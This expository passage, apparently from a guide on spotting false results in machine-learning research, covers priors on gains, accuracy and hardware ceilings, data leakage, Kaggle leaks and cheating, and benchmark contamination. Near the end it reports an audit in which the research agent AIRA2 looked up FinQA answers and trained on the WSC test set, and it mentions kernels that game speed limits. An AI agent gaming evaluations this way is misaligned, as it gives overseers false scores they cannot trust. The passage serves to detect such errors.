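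Nobody knew the protein's structure, so it could not have leaked to AlphaFold. Lupas's team had X-ray measurements of the protein but had never been able to interpret them. Using AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, they fitted a structure to the measurements within half an hour. AlphaFold had not used the measurements to make its prediction, so the agreement between the two was independent evidence that the program worked.

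### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

A field can also speed up without one famous result. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

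OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code, which makes them easier to compare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens were longer and OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerated the change of pace. It would not explain the steep fall among the later models.

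The old average rate also obscured a large step. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.08, which is more than three and a half years of progress at the average rate of 0.022 a year. A prior based on that rate would have made such a step look almost impossible, although the record already contained one. The prior should describe the sizes of individual steps, including the time and computing that went into each.

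The steep fall in 2026 may combine several smaller advances, in which case no single idea had to produce an extraordinary gain. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power within a few months.

Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in two indexes of general capability. It also reports that Anthropic's pretraining loss, too, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The faster progress in loss therefore justifies a wider prior for loss, but is weaker evidence of what to expect on other metrics.

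### How far to widen the prior

Earlier changes of pace were smaller. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on its capability index became 90% faster in April 2024, and cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the length of tasks that AI can complete. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes another near-doubling of pace, on Anthropic's own index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four metrics and found no acceleration in one of them, for which a single straight line was the best fit.

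The table gives an idea of how much these changes matter. It uses the same assumptions about errors as the illustrative example with fat-tailed real gains, but changes the scale of those gains.

| Assumption about real gains | Smallest gain for which error is the likelier explanation |
|---|---|
| The old record still applies | 4.8 points |
| 1% of real gains come from a distribution seven times as wide | 5.6 points |
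| 10% of real gains come from a distribution seven times as wide | 13 points |
| All real gains come from a distribution twice as wide | 8.6 points |
| All real gains come from a distribution seven times as wide | None |

In the last row the probability of error never exceeds about 13%, so the size of a gain alone would never make error the likelier explanation. That figure is too low for very large gains, because the example still assumes normally distributed errors, which makes huge errors too rare. But the table shows that a supervisor who widens the whole prior sevenfold gives up most of the protection it offered.

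A safer choice is a mixture that, when methods are stable, keeps most of the prior at its old width and sets aside perhaps 1% for a much wider distribution. A confirmed change of pace on the same metric would justify roughly doubling the width, in line with most of the accelerations above. A sevenfold increase makes sense only when checked results on that metric show one, as they did for OpenAI's loss. The evidence should come from results other than the one in question, because a large scoring error could otherwise widen the prior enough to look plausible.

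A change of scale, like a change of method, can make a real improvement larger. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that new algorithms from 2012 to 2023 brought larger efficiency gains as models used more computing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design that gives a 1.1× improvement in a small training run might give 4× in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing. Someone whose expectations come from five-minute experiments could therefore mistake a real gain in a large model for an error.

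### Ceilings on accuracy and log-loss

However wide the prior, it should give no weight to results above a ceiling. For accuracy, wrong labels in the test set can create one. Suppose that each label has a probability ρ of being wrong, regardless of what the example looks like, and that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. With K classes, a model whose true accuracy is a will have this measured accuracy on average:

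measured accuracy = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ / (K − 1)

The first term covers cases where the model and the label are both right. The second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to agree. Unless the labels are worse than random, the total is highest for a perfect model (a = 1), which scores 1 − ρ.

If 5% of test labels are wrong, the ceiling on accuracy is 95%. The number of wrong labels varies by chance, but in a test set of 10,000 examples the standard deviation is only about 0.22 percentage points, so a score of 96% would be more than four standard deviations above the ceiling. To reach it, the model would have to reproduce many of the wrong labels, and if the errors are random, it could hardly do so without having seen them.

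Real labelling mistakes often follow a pattern, which can make this ceiling too low. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, which suggests a ceiling of 94%. But if annotators confused the same two breeds of dog in both the training set and the test set, a model could learn the confusion from the training labels and legitimately score higher.

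Log-loss has a lower limit because some outcomes are unpredictable. Let q be the true probability of each outcome for a given input and p the probability that the model assigns to it. Summing over the outcomes, the expected log-loss is:

−Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln(q / p)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the outcome, which does not depend on the model. The second is never negative and equals zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. So no model's expected score can be below the entropy. In the chatbot contest, if voters split 50%, 30% and 20% among the three outcomes, the entropy is about 1.03. Giving each outcome a probability of one third scores 1.10, so a perfect model could lower that score by only 0.07.

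Nobody knows the true probabilities in that contest, but repeated votes on the same pairs of answers could give a cautious lower limit on log-loss. Let d be the probability that two people who judge the same pair vote differently. An inequality from information theory implies that the average entropy is at least 2 ln 2 × d, or about 1.39d. If people disagreed 30% of the time, the expected log-loss of any model that sees only the text would be at least about 0.42. A model might score slightly lower by luck on a small test set, and one with information about the individual voters could legitimately do better.

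The same limit applies to language models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". Many other words could follow "I really like", so no model can always predict the next word correctly. Nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary text or code. A valid score shows only that the limit is no higher than that score, so OpenAI's figure of about 0.76 does not show how much further the loss on its code can fall.

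### The hardware ceiling

Speed has a limit that one can calculate from a processor's specifications. The processor can perform only so many arithmetic operations per second, and can move only so much data to and from its main memory. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines the shortest possible time:

shortest time = max(operations / throughput, bytes / bandwidth)

*KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark that tests how well AI models write GPU kernels, works through the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100. The matrices are in BF16, which stores each number in two bytes.

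1. Every entry of the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The whole product takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations.
2. The processor must read two matrices and write one. That is 3 × 4096² numbers at two bytes each, or about 96 MB.
3. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
4. It can move about 3.35 TB per second, so the data transfer takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

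The arithmetic takes longer, so the product cannot take less than about 0.138 milliseconds. If a harness reports 0.05 milliseconds, something is wrong, regardless of the prior for kernel speedups. The limit assumes that the processor works at full capacity throughout and that the program starts instantly. Real kernels fall short of this, so Scaling Intelligence Lab advises checking even a time that matches the limit.

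The same speedup can be ordinary for one kernel and impossible for another. Suppose the existing program multiplies the matrices in 0.20 milliseconds. The largest possible speedup is then 0.20 / 0.138, or about 1.45×, so the program's speed cannot be doubled. If the program took 2 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup would be about 14.5×.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems from the chipmaker NVIDIA, found almost no correlation (0.10) between an agent's speedup over PyTorch and its remaining distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the theoretical minimum time. The benchmark therefore scores each kernel by how much of the gap it closes between a fixed baseline and the hardware limit. In a test of NVIDIA's own agent, the median score corresponded to closing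 about 63% of that gap.

### When the ceiling is wrong

Lin and colleagues calculate their limits with a tool called SOLAR. It traces a PyTorch program to find its operations and the shapes of its tensors (the arrays of numbers the program works on). It then rewrites the operations in a standard mathematical form, counts the arithmetic and the data transfers, and applies the formula above. SOLAR uses the tensors' shapes but not their values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts that depend on those values.

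Counting operations from shape alone gives 137 billion for the product of any two 4096 × 4096 matrices. If one matrix is known to be all zeros, a program can fill the result with zeros and do no multiplication. Repeated rows and other regular patterns also allow savings that SOLAR does not count.

Algebra can make a calculation unnecessary even when the inputs are unpredictable. Scaling Intelligence Lab mentions the mean of a softmax, which METR had flagged in the original KernelBench. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive values that add up to 1, so the mean of n such values is always 1/n. A program that returns this constant is correct for every input and can beat a limit that assumes the full calculation. The task is flawed because it can be solved without the work it was supposed to measure.

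The limit also depends on the algorithm. The 137 billion operations assume the ordinary way of multiplying matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that splits each matrix into quarters and uses seven smaller multiplications instead of the usual eight. Ignoring the extra additions, applying this method once would lower the limit from 0.138 milliseconds to about 0.121. In practice, the additions and extra memory traffic often cancel the saving, but a time of 0.13 milliseconds would be mathematically possible.

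The memory term has a similar weakness because it assumes that all the data comes from main memory, when some may still be in the processor's small, fast cache from the previous run. A kernel that does little arithmetic could then finish sooner than the limit allows. SOL-ExecBench clears this cache before every timed run. If a kernel still beats SOLAR's limit, Lin and colleagues review the limit and inspect the kernel for signs of gaming.

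## Leakage between training and test data

Leakage often produces false scores that don't exceed any ceiling, because it may give a model only some of the answers.

### What counts as legitimate information

The standard definition comes from *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Shachar Kaufman, Saharon Rosset and colleagues. Leakage, they write, introduces information about the target, the quantity to be predicted, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What is legitimate depends on the prediction. Let legit(y) be everything that the person making the prediction can observe for the purpose of predicting y. A fair test then meets two conditions:

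1. Every feature (input variable) of a test case with target y belongs to legit(y).
2. Every training example, including its label, belongs to legit(y) for every y in the test set.

The target itself never belongs to legit(y). If the task is to predict the future, legit(y) contains only what someone could have known before the outcome.

*Target Leakage in ML* (Guts, 2018) gives an example that breaks the first condition. A bank wants to predict which loans will go bad, and one column in its records counts the late-payment reminders sent to each borrower. The bank keeps updating each record, so an old loan's count includes reminders sent long after the loan was approved, while a new applicant's count is always zero. The column looks ordinary, and it is illegitimate only because its values include information from after the approval.

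Kaufman and Rosset's team recommend recording, as the data is collected, when each value can legitimately be used, and then keeping learning separate from prediction. The modeller fits everything, including the averages used for scaling and the choice of features, on the training set alone and then applies it to the test set.

The definition refers to how people will use the model, information that a data file rarely includes. A research agent that receives only a file and a metric may be unable to tell whether a column is legitimate.

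### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) divides leakage into eight types. The examples in the table are simplified from errors in published research.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test a formula for predicting divorce on the couples they used to derive it. |
| Preprocessing on both sets together | Researchers copy the rare cases of premature birth to balance their data, then split it. |
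| Feature selection on both sets together | Researchers pick the genes that best match a diagnosis across all patients, then split the patients. |
| Duplicates | The same toxicity record appears in both sets. |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. |
| Temporal leakage | A model trained on data from 1995 predicts wars in 1990. |
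| Dependence between the sets | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets, although doctors would use the model on new patients. |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Researchers leave borderline cases of autism out of the test set, which makes diagnosis look easier. |

The last type would not count as leakage under the 2012 definition, because in the autism example the model receives no information about the test answers. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because the score still misrepresents how well the model performs on the cases that the researchers make claims about.

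Their 2022 survey collected 20 papers that reported such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 studies. By May 2024, the list on the project's web page, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies. Twenty of the 41 papers state how many studies they checked, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 (55%). The share ranged from 15% in a review of neuroimaging to 100% in reviews of satellite imaging and family research.

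This isn't an error rate for science as a whole, because the survey is not a random sample and people are more likely to audit a field if they already suspect a problem. But most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some errors. Even a much lower rate would exceed the 2.6% estimated from Bing's experiments. In the earlier illustrative example with fat-tailed real gains, if half of all results were faulty, error would become the more likely explanation at a gain of about 1.6 points instead of 4.8.

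### Preprocessing before the split

Preprocessing can create a false gain even when a data set contains nothing to learn. Suppose a data set has 100 rows, 50 in each of two classes, with the labels assigned at random. Each row has 10,000 features of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. No method can classify more than 50% of new rows correctly on average.

An agent first selects features by calculating the difference between the two classes' averages on each one. Chance alone gives these differences a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent keeps the 20 features with the largest differences and notes which class has the higher average on each. It sets aside half the rows as a test set only after making this selection. Its model adds up the 20 features, reversing the sign of those on which the second class was higher, and predicts the first class if the total is positive.

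The 20 chosen features differ between the classes by about 0.67 on average. Because the agent measured the differences on all 100 rows, they are present in the test rows too. The total averages about +6.7 for one class and −6.7 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the model classifies about 93% of the test rows correctly. The false gain grows with the number of features searched:

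| Noise features searched | Expected accuracy, selection before the split | Expected accuracy, selection on training rows only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 50% |

Someone who knew the field might doubt the 93%, but 78% would look like a decent result on many problems. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, describes a more extreme simulation with 50 rows and 5,000 noise features. Selecting features before cross-validation gave an average error of 3%, when the true error was 50%.

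Oversampling means copying rows from a rare class until the classes are the same size. Now suppose that 10 of the 100 rows are labeled positive and 90 negative, again at random. The agent repeats each positive row until it appears nine times, which makes 90 rows in each class, and then splits the 180 rows into equal training and test sets. Its model gives each test row the label of the most similar training row.

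Almost every positive test row (about 99.6%) has an exact copy in the training half, so the model labels it correctly. A negative test row has no copy, and its nearest match is equally likely to be any of about 45 distinct negative rows and 10 distinct positive ones, so the model labels it correctly about 82% of the time. Overall accuracy is about 91%. If the agent had split the data first and copied rows only within the training half, the model's accuracy averaged over the two classes would have been 50%. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, traces exaggerated claims across research on premature birth to oversampling before the split.

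Scaling can break the same rule, but this usually does far less harm. To scale a feature, the agent subtracts the feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. If the agent calculates these from all 100 rows, information about the test features enters the training data, and both *REFORMS* and Guts class this as leakage. But the calculation never uses the labels, so the expected accuracy on this data set stays at 50%. Amit Moscovich and Saharon Rosset have shown that preprocessing without labels can bias a score in either direction. Still, this mistake is unlikely to explain a very large gain, so a supervisor who finds it should fix it and keep looking for another cause.

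### The civil war papers

Imputation, which means filling in missing values, is another preprocessing step that can cause leakage. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan picked out the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and imputation caused it in three of them. The four papers with leakage were also the only ones to report that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

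The four papers were by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Aaron Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019). The first three measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The fourth used accuracy. The table compares the leading complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression.

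| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

Correcting the errors reversed the complex models' advantage in the first two papers and cut it to 0.01 in Wang's. In the fourth, where the error came from features that stood in for the outcome, an advantage of 0.002 remained. But a rule that predicted a repeat of the previous year was right 97.5% of the time, more often than either model.

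Muchlinski and colleagues' test data were missing more than 95% of their values, and 70 of the 90 variables had none. The imputation software filled the gaps using patterns from the training data, and it treated the outcome, war or peace, as a known variable. The filled-in values therefore carried information about the test answers. For example, the values filled in for agricultural exports as a share of the economy fell in a narrow range for peaceful cases, which hardly overlapped with the range for wars.

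The complex model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree can learn that cases within a narrow range of a variable's values are peaceful. Logistic regression could not make full use of this pattern because it assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with each variable. A leak that affects every method in a comparison can therefore still produce a gain for one of them.

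Two published critiques of the Muchlinski paper had missed the imputation error. Kapoor and Narayanan found all four problems in the code and data, and they say that no one could have found any of them by reading the papers.

They also simulated the imputation error with one feature whose average differed between the two classes by one standard deviation. With complete data, the best possible rule is right about 69% of the time, and deleting values should push accuracy towards 50%. But when they filled the gaps in the training and test sets together, accuracy rose as they deleted more values, a pattern that points to an error even when the improvement is small.

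### Duplicated test rows

SARCOS is a set of measurements from a robot arm with seven joints. The task is to predict the torque (turning force) at each joint from the joints' positions, speeds and accelerations. The test set has 4,449 rows, and 4,445 of them also appear in the training set. A program that looked up each test row in the training data would be exactly right on 99.9% of the test set.

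Researchers used this test set for years. In their 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, a flexible method of fitting curves to data, Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams reported a standardised error of 0.011 on SARCOS, against 0.075 for linear regression. A flexible method should fit data from a moving robot arm much better than a straight line does, so readers had little reason to be suspicious of the gap. They also couldn't tell from it how much the duplicates had contributed.

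The data-sharing site OpenML now distributes only the training rows because of leakage, according to its *sarcos* entry. According to another version of the entry, these rows come from 7.5 minutes of movement recorded 100 times a second. Splitting them at random would give many test rows a near-identical neighbour in the training set, recorded a hundredth of a second earlier or later.

The effect of partial duplication is easy to estimate. If a model gets a share *a* of ordinary test cases right, and a share *d* of the test set consists of duplicates that it has memorised, then:

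measured accuracy = a + d(1 − a)

A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 87.4% on a test set with 37% duplicates. If duplicates are no harder than other cases, as the formula assumes, they remove at most a share *d* of the model's errors, so a small overlap can produce only a modest false gain.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audited the UCR archive, a collection of 128 data sets for testing programs that classify time series. In 41 of them, the test set was not independent of the training set. Seventeen had exact duplicates, and the worst was PowerCons, where 67 of the 180 test series (37%) also appeared in the training set. For another 65 data sets, the archive lacks the information needed to check whether the two sets came from separate sources.

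The assumption about difficulty can fail. SoundDesc is a collection of sound recordings with written descriptions, used to test programs that match recordings to descriptions. *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training* (2023) describes an experiment that removed 1,388 of SoundDesc's 23,085 training files because they duplicated evaluation recordings. Scores fell significantly. The researchers also trained models with the same number of files removed at random, to check that the smaller training set was not the cause. On the 648 test items that had duplicates, the model trained without the duplicates scored below its own average for the whole test. Those items were harder than usual, so the leak had helped more than the formula would predict.

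Duplicates can also lower a score. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test sets of every image collection it examined, with overlaps of up to 10%. Most overlaps inflated the results, but some reduced them because the two copies of an image had different labels.

### Leaks in Kaggle contests

Contests offer some protection because the organisers withhold the test answers and calculate the scores. Entrants have still recovered the answers, sometimes from the contest data itself.

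The 2011 Social Network Challenge, run on Kaggle for the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN), asked 119 teams to predict friendship links between users of a website. The organisers replaced the users' names with random numbers and withheld some of the links. The test set contained 8,960 possible links, half real and half invented. During the contest, entrants learned on its forum that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

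Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, won a link-prediction contest by downloading a large part of Flickr's public network and matching its users to the contest's numbered users by their patterns of connections. This identified both users in 64.7% of the test links. In the final entry, they looked up the answers for about three-quarters of the test links in their copy of Flickr and used an ordinary prediction model for the rest. The entry scored an AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.969 for the runner-up, which used link prediction alone.

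Once the eventual winners had a clear lead, they voluntarily told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and remarked on its novelty. Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote the leakage survey, said the team had entered to draw attention to the risk.

The 2018 Santander Value Prediction Challenge had a leak in the structure of its data. The bank asked entrants to predict the value of customers' transactions from nearly 5,000 unnamed columns, with the rows and columns shuffled. The metric was the root-mean-square error of the logarithm of the value. *Beating The Best* (Muir, 2019) reports that one entrant reached 0.70 while hundreds of others were at about 1.6 to 1.7. The leader's typical prediction was therefore wrong by a factor of about two, and the others' by a factor of about five.

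The columns turned out to be sequences of events in a customer's history. Some rows repeated the values of others, shifted by a step or two, as if they showed the same customer at a later date. Once entrants put the rows and columns back in order, they could read the target of one row from the contents of another. Muir's model scored 1.306 without these answers and 0.518 with them. If the leaked answers were exact and the other rows were no easier to predict than before, a fall of that size means the leak revealed about 84% of the scored answers.

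The gap was visible on the public leaderboard, and competitors protested. Kaggle said that it could not disclose the extent of any leakage and that the host had decided to continue the contest unchanged. Exploiting the leak then became part of competing.

The winners of the 2019 PetFinder.my contest cheated. Entrants had to predict how quickly animals listed on a Malaysian adoption website would find homes. The winning team obtained the hidden test answers and disguised them among the outside data its program used. The team applied the answers to only about one animal in ten, which kept its score believable, and won the $10,000 first prize.

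Benjamin Minixhofer, another competitor, discovered the deception months later while helping the website use the winning programs. Without the hidden answers, the team would have finished around 100th. In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one of its members.

### Absurd scores and believable ones

We can use these cases to test whether a large gain is a warning sign. The table gives each gain as the share of the comparison result's error that the leaky result appeared to remove. For AUC and accuracy, the error is 1 minus the score.

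| Case | Score with leak | Comparison | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, civil war | 0.94 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, civil war | 0.91 | 0.77 | 61% |
| Santander, first leader | 0.70 | about 1.65 | about 58% |
| Muchlinski and colleagues, civil war | 0.94 | 0.90 | 40% |
| Social Network Challenge | 0.981 | 0.969 | 39% |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, civil war | 0.990 | 0.987 | 23% |

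No threshold on this scale separates these leaks from real advances. A supervisor who checked every gain above 50% would have caught the top three leaks and missed the other three. The same rule would have flagged AlphaFold 2, whose error was 66% below that of the next-best method. The gains from the bottom three leaks are no larger than the yearly improvements in the ImageNet contest from 2012 to 2014. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the metrics differ.

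The size of a gain is also a weaker guide to leaks that an agent inherits than to those it creates. A leak in a shared data set usually raises the baseline's score too, so subtracting one score from the other hides much of the effect. In the Muchlinski row, the leak raised the random forest's AUC by about 0.30, but the reported gain was only 0.04 because the leak had also inflated the logistic regressions. If an agent's own change introduces the leak, the baseline doesn't benefit, and the whole effect appears as a gain.

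Some leaks produce scores that are obviously implausible. In *Critical Data Leakage*, BigZ (2026) warned other entrants in a contest on Zindi, an African data-science site, that anyone could score a perfect 1.0 without training a model. The organisers had apparently sorted the rows by label before splitting them, so a row's position revealed its label. BigZ posted the warning in June 2026, the day after the contest began.

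*95% Accuracy notebooks*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, describes another large gap between scores, this time in a Kaggle contest on cryptocurrency prices run by the trading firm DRW. The writer's ordinary models reached correlations of about 0.05 to 0.07 with the true values, while the best public entry reached about 0.95. The host had already cancelled all earlier submissions because of malpractice and issued new data.

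An impossible score can have causes other than leakage. In *Target leakage?*, a discussion on the contest site AIcrowd, an entrant insisted that nobody could have scored 294 unless the answers had leaked. The organisers agreed that the score was wrong, but blamed the way their scoring handled missing prices. The team that received the score had itself reported the problem.

How much a leak raises a score depends mainly on how many test answers it reveals and how fully the model uses them. The Zindi leak revealed all the test answers. The PetFinder.my team chose to use a tenth of the answers in its competition. SARCOS also revealed nearly all of its test answers, but a model that fits a smooth curve to the data does not reproduce every training row exactly, so its score could remain believable.

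### When the signal is also available in use

A surprisingly strong predictor may be legitimate. In the civil war data, the previous year's state of war or peace predicts the current year's with 97.5% accuracy. Forecasters would have that information, so using it is fair, although a complex model can then add little accuracy.

The blood-pressure example is harder to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a criticism of a study that used prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. If the model is meant for new patients with no diagnosis, the prescriptions will not exist yet, and using them is leakage. If the clinic already knows about a prescription, the 2012 definition seems to allow its use. Kapoor and Narayanan object even then, because a doctor must already have found the condition, which makes the prediction trivial. But someone filling gaps in old medical records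 might have good reason to use the prescriptions.

Other signals are available only in some settings. *controlling leaks*, an article from Statistics.com, describes a model that learned to recognise malignant moles partly from rulers in the photographs. Doctors had placed rulers only beside moles they thought likely to be malignant, so the model was partly copying their judgement. Its score might hold up in the same clinic, where the rulers would still be present, but would probably fall sharply on photographs that patients take at home. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) describes a similar grey area, in which knowledge about a field improves a model now but may stop being true later.

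Sometimes two uses of the same data require opposite splits. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* distinguishes between recognising an action, such as a type of hand grasp, and recognising the person who performs it. Each person must appear on only one side of the split if the test is whether a program can recognise grasps by new people, but the test set must contain new recordings of people in the training set if the program is meant to identify those people.

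The Santander leak combined a legitimate discovery with an illegitimate one. Muir argues that the supposed leaks were customers' histories, which a bank would want to use. This is true of the order of the columns, because the bank knows when its customers' past transactions took place. But the leak also involved reading a target from a later record of the same customer, which would not exist when the bank needed the prediction. Muir's scores do not cleanly separate the effects of the two discoveries, because the model that scored 1.306 had trained on 7,837 extra rows, apparently test rows whose targets the leak had revealed.

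The Social Network Challenge raises the same issue about outside data. The contest was meant to improve link prediction, and looking up the links doesn't do that, even though Flickr's links were public and anyone predicting them in practice could have looked them up. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contests restrict outside data and require winners to submit their code, but warn that neither measure would stop a careful cheat, who could train a model on recovered answers and hide the effect among its many settings. The person who sets a research agent's task can at least specify in advance which outside sources the agent may use and what information will exist when the model makes its predictions.

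## Test material already inside a pretrained model

A research agent can end up with a model trained on test answers without intending to cheat. It usually starts from a model that somebody else has pretrained, whose training data may have included test material, a problem called contamination. Other kinds of leakage come from how an experimenter collects, prepares or splits data. With contamination, the experimenter can do all of that correctly and still get a false score, because the answers are already in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or in a file that the agent downloads.

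MLE-bench is exposed to this problem. Kaggle usually keeps its test answers private, so MLE-bench may take its test rows from Kaggle's public training data. *CoMind* (2025), which describes another research agent, points out that publicly available models may have trained on those rows. CoMind's developers therefore restricted its access to public data sets and also entered it in eight Kaggle contests that were still running.

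### Four kinds of prior exposure

Contamination can affect the model that runs the research agent and writes its code, or the model that makes predictions as part of the agent's solution. If the prediction model has memorised test answers, the score is false. If the agent's model has memorised a winning method, the score may be sound, because the method works on held-out data, but the agent has discovered nothing new.

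Prior exposure takes four main forms:

- Verbatim copies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of large text collections for benchmark questions. In DCLM-baseline, a collection of filtered web text, it found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 32.6% of those in the science test ARC-Challenge.
- Paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They found at least one such example for every problem in the coding test MBPP and for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the paraphrases.
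- Published solutions. *AgentGA* (2026) notes that a model may have read the winning code for a Kaggle contest, advice on useful features, or discussions of leaks in the contest data. An agent that remembers a leak can exploit it, which makes the score false as well as unoriginal.
- Closely related tasks. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another has a head start on any similar test, even if it has never seen the questions.

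### The audit of AIRA2's record-beating results

An audit by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, published in March 2026, includes examples of several of these. They ran AIRA2 three or four times on each of the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench, which come from recent machine-learning research. Six of AIRA2's 11 record-beating results were clean, and the paper's abstract counts only those six.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported the gains shown in the table for clean results. The other gains come from the agent's best score on each task. The third column gives the share of the remaining error that the agent removed, assuming the lowest possible error is zero.

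| Task | Gain over previous best | Share of error removed | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, programming | 50% | 12% | Model had probably trained on the problems |
| Molecules, spatial extent | 29% | 29% | Clean |
| FinQA, financial questions | 28% | 100% | Agent looked up the answers |
| Molecules, free energy | 26% | 26% | Clean |
| Molecules, internal energy | 22% | 22% | Clean |
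| Rideshare demand | 10% | 10% | Clean |
| Molecules, heat capacity | 8% | 8% | Clean |
| SICK, sentence similarity | 6% | 37% | Model had trained on a related task |
| Winogrande, pronouns | 6% | 34% | Clean |
| WSC, pronouns | 4% | 100% | Agent trained on the test set |
| SICK, sentence classification | 3% | 30% | Model had trained on a related task |

The size of a gain was a poor indicator of whether the result was flagged. The median gain was 16% for the clean results and 6% for the flagged ones. A supervisor who read the code only for gains above 20% would have checked five solutions, found problems in two, and missed problems in three of the other six.

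Ranking the results by share of error removed singles out the two perfect scores, FinQA and WSC. But it moves APPS from the top of the list to near the bottom, and it still doesn't separate the SICK results from the clean ones. Eleven results from one agent are too few to establish how well the size of a gain identifies contaminated results in general, but they do show that a modest gain can come from training on the test set.

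The perfect FinQA score came from one of four runs. That run matched questions to downloaded answers and used a trained model only for the questions it could not match. The four runs averaged 0.67, below the previous best of 0.78. The other three must therefore have averaged about 0.56, so anyone who compared the runs would have noticed the outlier.

Repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error in the WSC result, because every run that beat the record trained on the original benchmark's validation set, which AIRS-Bench uses as its test set. Those runs averaged 0.995. An agent could make this mistake while trying to follow the rules, since researchers often train a final model on validation data.

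The SICK results are harder to judge. Both tasks use pairs of sentences, and the agent chose models already trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. SICK's classification task uses the same three categories, so the agent could keep even the model's final layer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues object that most of the model's skill came from this earlier training rather than from SICK's small training set, though they do not call this explicit leakage.

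The paper's classification isn't entirely consistent. It states that every record-beating result in language or code raised a concern, yet the results it lists as clean include Winogrande, a language task that the agent solved with a pretrained model.

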